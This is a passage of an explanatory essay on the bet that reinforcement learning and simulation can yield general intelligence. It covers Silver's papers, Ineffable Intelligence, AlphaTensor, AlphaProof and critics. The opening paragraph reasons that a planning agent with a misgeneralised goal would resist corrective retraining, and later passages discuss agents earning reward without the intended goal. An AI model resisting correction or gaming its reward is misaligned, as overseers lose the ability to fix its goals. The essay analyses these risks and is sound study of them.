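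Turner's view therefore affects which objective an agent would preserve, but it doesn't refute the argument about preserving objectives. Suppose the CoinRun agent could plan, knew about its training and actually had the goal of running right. If its designers proposed to correct this by retraining it with coins in random places, the retraining would work against that goal. The agent would then have a reason to resist the correction, even though its reward had always been for coins.

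## Ineffable Intelligence: the proposal to reach general intelligence by reward and simulation

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company that aims to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every important way. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's research on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He believes that this method of learning from reward, which produced those programs, can also produce general intelligence if the learner's world is rich enough. He explained his reasoning in two papers before starting the company.

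### One reward, many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward is enough* that perception, memory and social intelligence all develop because they help an agent earn a single reward. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves about the hiding places.

"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and set up a pebble-collecting company. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters, because almost any goal in a complicated world requires much the same abilities.

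This claim is stronger than saying that rewards can train any particular skill. A designer can teach an agent to write grammatical sentences by rewarding them. The hypothesis is that an agent would learn language without any such reward if talking to people helped it get pebbles.

Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as important evidence. It was rewarded only for the result of the game, yet it learned about openings, endgames and king safety. But chess and Go are simple worlds, so the step to general intelligence is an extrapolation. They call it a conjecture and do not guarantee that an agent could learn from a practical amount of experience.

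TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". The squirrel example illustrates the problem. Silver and colleagues say that maximising survival time or reproductive success would produce many of the same abilities, which they take as a sign that many rewards lead to intelligence. But a hypothesis that fits all these rewards is very hard to test by watching squirrels. An artificial agent would allow a better test, because its designers know which reward it received.

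### Rewards that measure results

Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that game-playing agents never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems where success is hard to define. Language models are far more general, but they learn mainly from what people have written. People also often rate a model's answers without seeing what happens when someone follows them. For example, an expert who rates a cake recipe just by reading it may mark down a strange one that would have made a good cake.

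Silver and Sutton would use grounded rewards, which measure results. For a cake, the reward could come from someone who bakes it, eats it and reports how it tasted. A health assistant could be rewarded based on the user's heart rate and sleep, and an agent that designs materials could be rewarded based on their strength. Agents would also keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

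Users would state a goal in ordinary words, and a neural network would turn it into a reward by choosing and combining measurements. Learning would happen at two levels. The agent would try to increase the reward, and the system would adjust the reward to increase the user's satisfaction.

Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the reward is a weighted sum of three scores. The agent finds that when it suggests late-night walks, the user takes more steps but sleeps less.

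| Score | Effect of late walks | Original weight | Weight after the user complains of tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | +0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sleep | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Resting heart rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Change in reward** | | **+0.08** | **−0.08** |

With the original weights, late walks increase the reward, so the agent keeps suggesting them. After the complaint, suggesting them lowers the reward, so the agent learns to stop.

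The Quake III agents' internal rewards changed similarly, but the game recorded who had won. A health assistant would depend on what the user reports, and people can be pleased with advice that harms them in the long run. Measurements can also mislead. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as a reward for teaching Spanish, but a pupil may pass by memorising model answers. As in CoinRun, the agent could then earn the reward without learning the intended goal.

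Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward bit by bit, for example when they worry that an agent is making too many paperclips. They accept that this does not guarantee a good result. Correction works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the agent does not resist.

### The company's plan

According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver considers large language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. His startup, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying a different approach. Cooley, the company's law firm, reports in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) that the startup raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5.1 billion valuation, and calls this Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major fundraising). UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m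 seed round* (2026) lists the British government's Sovereign AI Unit among the backers.

Sequoia Capital, one of the two lead investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn without pre-training or imitation in "a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation. This is stricter than the 2025 paper, in which agents would learn mostly from experience and get many of their rewards from real life.

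*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company had chosen Google to supply its computing and had no product. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that six "cofounders" had since joined, including Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on the Quake III agent, and Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the discovered learning rule Disco57. For now, the evidence for the company's approach comes from earlier research, and the strongest of it is in mathematics.

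### Turning multiplication into a game

In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, which adapts AlphaZero's method to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance when they run neural networks. The aim is to use as few multiplications as possible, because large matrices are split into blocks of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes much longer than adding them.

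Multiplying two complex numbers gives a small version of the same game. The product of *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di* has a real part, *ac* − *bd*, and an imaginary part, *ad* + *bc*. The obvious method takes four multiplications. To turn the search for a better one into a game:

1. Write down how many times each of the products *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd* appears in each part of the answer. These eight numbers are the starting position.
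2. Let each move be one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of *a* and *b*, a combination of *c* and *d*, and how often to count the result in each part of the answer.
3. Subtract what the move contributes from the eight numbers.
4. End the game when all the numbers are zero, and charge one point per move.

Three moves are enough.

| Move | Real: *ac* | *ad* | *bc* | *bd* | Imaginary: *ac* | *ad* | *bc* | *bd* |
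|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*), added to the imaginary part | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| *ac*, added to the real part and subtracted from the imaginary part | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| *bd*, subtracted from both parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The moves give a correct method because (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd* equals *ad* + *bc*. The first move leaves four nonzero numbers, as many as at the start, so a player who only tried to clear numbers quickly would reject it. Search and a learned value function help with choices like this.

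For two four-by-four matrices, the position contains 4,096 numbers and a move sets 48 coefficients. If each coefficient can take five values, there are 5⁴⁸, or about 10³³, possible moves. The obvious method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the fewest multiplications known for a four-by-five matrix times a five-by-five matrix from 80 to 76.

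Before AlphaTensor could learn, mathematicians had to show that every way of reaching zero gives a correct multiplication method. This provided exact rules, an automatic check and an obvious score. The designers also generated practice positions with known solutions by choosing the moves first and adding up their contributions. When they wanted methods that ran fast on a particular chip, they added the measured running time to the score. AlphaTensor discovered new mathematics, but people had already found the game and decided what counted as a good result.

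### Formal proof as a game

DeepMind's AlphaProof similarly treats mathematical proof as a game. It works in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The position is the set of statements still to be proved, a move is one step of reasoning, and the game ends when no statements are left. In a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even, for example, the first move could split the problem into two easier statements, one for even *n* and one for odd *n*.

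Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that it combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

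Lean and a large library of definitions had to exist first, and people translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the translation matches the original problem or that the theorem is worth proving.

AlphaProof started from human proofs and language models, so it is better evidence for reinforcement learning than for Ineffable's version of it. Hassabis adds that a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Neither AlphaTensor nor AlphaProof had to deal with another party, so they provide little evidence about strategy, but they show that AlphaZero's method is useful outside board games when people can find a suitable game.

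### One number or several

In their 2021 paper, Silver and colleagues assume that a single number, called a scalar reward, can represent whatever an agent should care about. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept this for Go but not for less restricted problems, where aims conflict. Silver and colleagues had suggested combining several aims in a weighted sum, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that this can rule out sensible compromises.

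Suppose a delivery robot can drive in three ways. Reckless driving scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, timid driving scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and careful driving scores 4 for each. If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights gives careful driving the highest total, although many people would prefer it.

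However, a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. If the robot receives the lower of its two scores at the end of each journey, careful driving earns 4 and the others earn nothing. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as a rule that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. No single number can represent this rule if both quantities vary continuously. In practice, measurements have limited precision, so a large enough weight on safety would have the same effect.

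Their argument about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that receives only the total reward cannot work out how much of it came from speed. If its owner starts to care more about safety, the agent has to learn again from the new reward. An agent that receives separate scores can learn about several possible combinations of them in advance and switch almost immediately.

The 2025 proposal accepts part of this argument. It uses many measurements and lets users change how the system combines them, but the agent still maximises one number at a time.

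Strategy often involves conflicting aims. A negotiator may want a good price now and the other side's trust next year. Vamplew and colleagues note that when each player has several objectives, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, so the usual definition of good play may not help.

### Practice and built-in knowledge

François Chollet's objection follows from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can produce it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. AlphaZero played 44 million, about 400 times as many.

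Silver and colleagues could reply that a changing world rewards quick learning. Their example is a fruit-eating animal that may come across a new tree every day, so it has to apply what it learned from the old ones. DeepMind's AdA agent offers some support, although it learned quickly only when the rules were like those in its training.

The amount of practice matters more outside a simulation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however good the AI that designed it.

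The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that AlphaZero did not start from a blank slate. Its designers had built in the tree search, for example. He thinks general intelligence will need much more innate structure, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes.

Later programs learned some of what AlphaZero's designers had supplied. MuZero learned to predict the effects of moves, and Disco57's learning rule was also learned from experience. Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge must be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. The disagreement is about how much designers must supply, and board games can't settle it because their rules already divide the world into pieces, squares and moves.

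### A world larger than any simulator

Richard Sutton co-wrote both of Silver's papers but has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Like Savage's warning about small worlds, the hypothesis implies that any simplified model leaves out something that may matter later.

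Sutton's view is compatible with learning from reward, but it counts against relying on a simulator alone. Silver may largely agree, since he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". A simulator can be useful without covering every situation, as flight simulators are for pilots, so an agent could train in one first and then continue learning in the world.

Continued learning doesn't remove every weakness. KataGo kept training on examples of the ring attack but still lost to new variants of it. An agent that learns in the real world may also have to make a serious mistake before it can learn from it.

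### Inventing a game worth playing

Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, praises AlphaGo's originality in Go but thinks true invention would require a system to invent a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go".

A program could measure some qualities of a good game. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, used AlphaZero to estimate the advantage of moving first in new variants of chess. A designer could reward a program for finding games with balanced chances, short rules and plenty of room for players to improve, but a game that scored well on these measures might still be dull.

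People could judge the games instead. Silver and colleagues allow for human feedback when a goal is hard to define, and this might well produce enjoyable games. But a game's depth can take a long time to judge, as with Go, which people have studied for many centuries. An AI would learn very slowly if each reward took even a few years to arrive.

### Can anyone specify a rich enough world?

The two sides disagree most about whether anyone can specify a simulator and a reward rich enough to teach general strategy. In the pebble example, the reward looks easy to specify, but all the difficulty lies in building the environment. An agent on a real beach could learn to persuade people because there are people there, whereas a simulated agent could learn this only if the designers included characters with their own aims who could refuse. To learn to set up a company, it would also need customers,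 competitors and laws.

Other learning agents could provide some of this variety, as they do in self-play. But in seven-player Diplomacy, DORA learned by playing against copies of itself and did poorly among programs that had learned from people. Realistic characters would probably require data about real people. Even if the designers used such data only to build the world, the agent would still learn from it indirectly.

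Supporters can answer that the simulation does not have to resemble human society. If its situations were varied enough, an agent might learn to work out what any unfamiliar party wants, much as AdA learned to investigate unfamiliar rules. Sceptics may reply that the agent might learn to handle only the kinds of variation its designers thought of.

A good test would put an agent trained without human data in situations designed by people outside the company. The agent would have to deal with unfamiliar parties without retraining or seeing a score. If it did well in many such situations, the sceptics' case would be much weaker.
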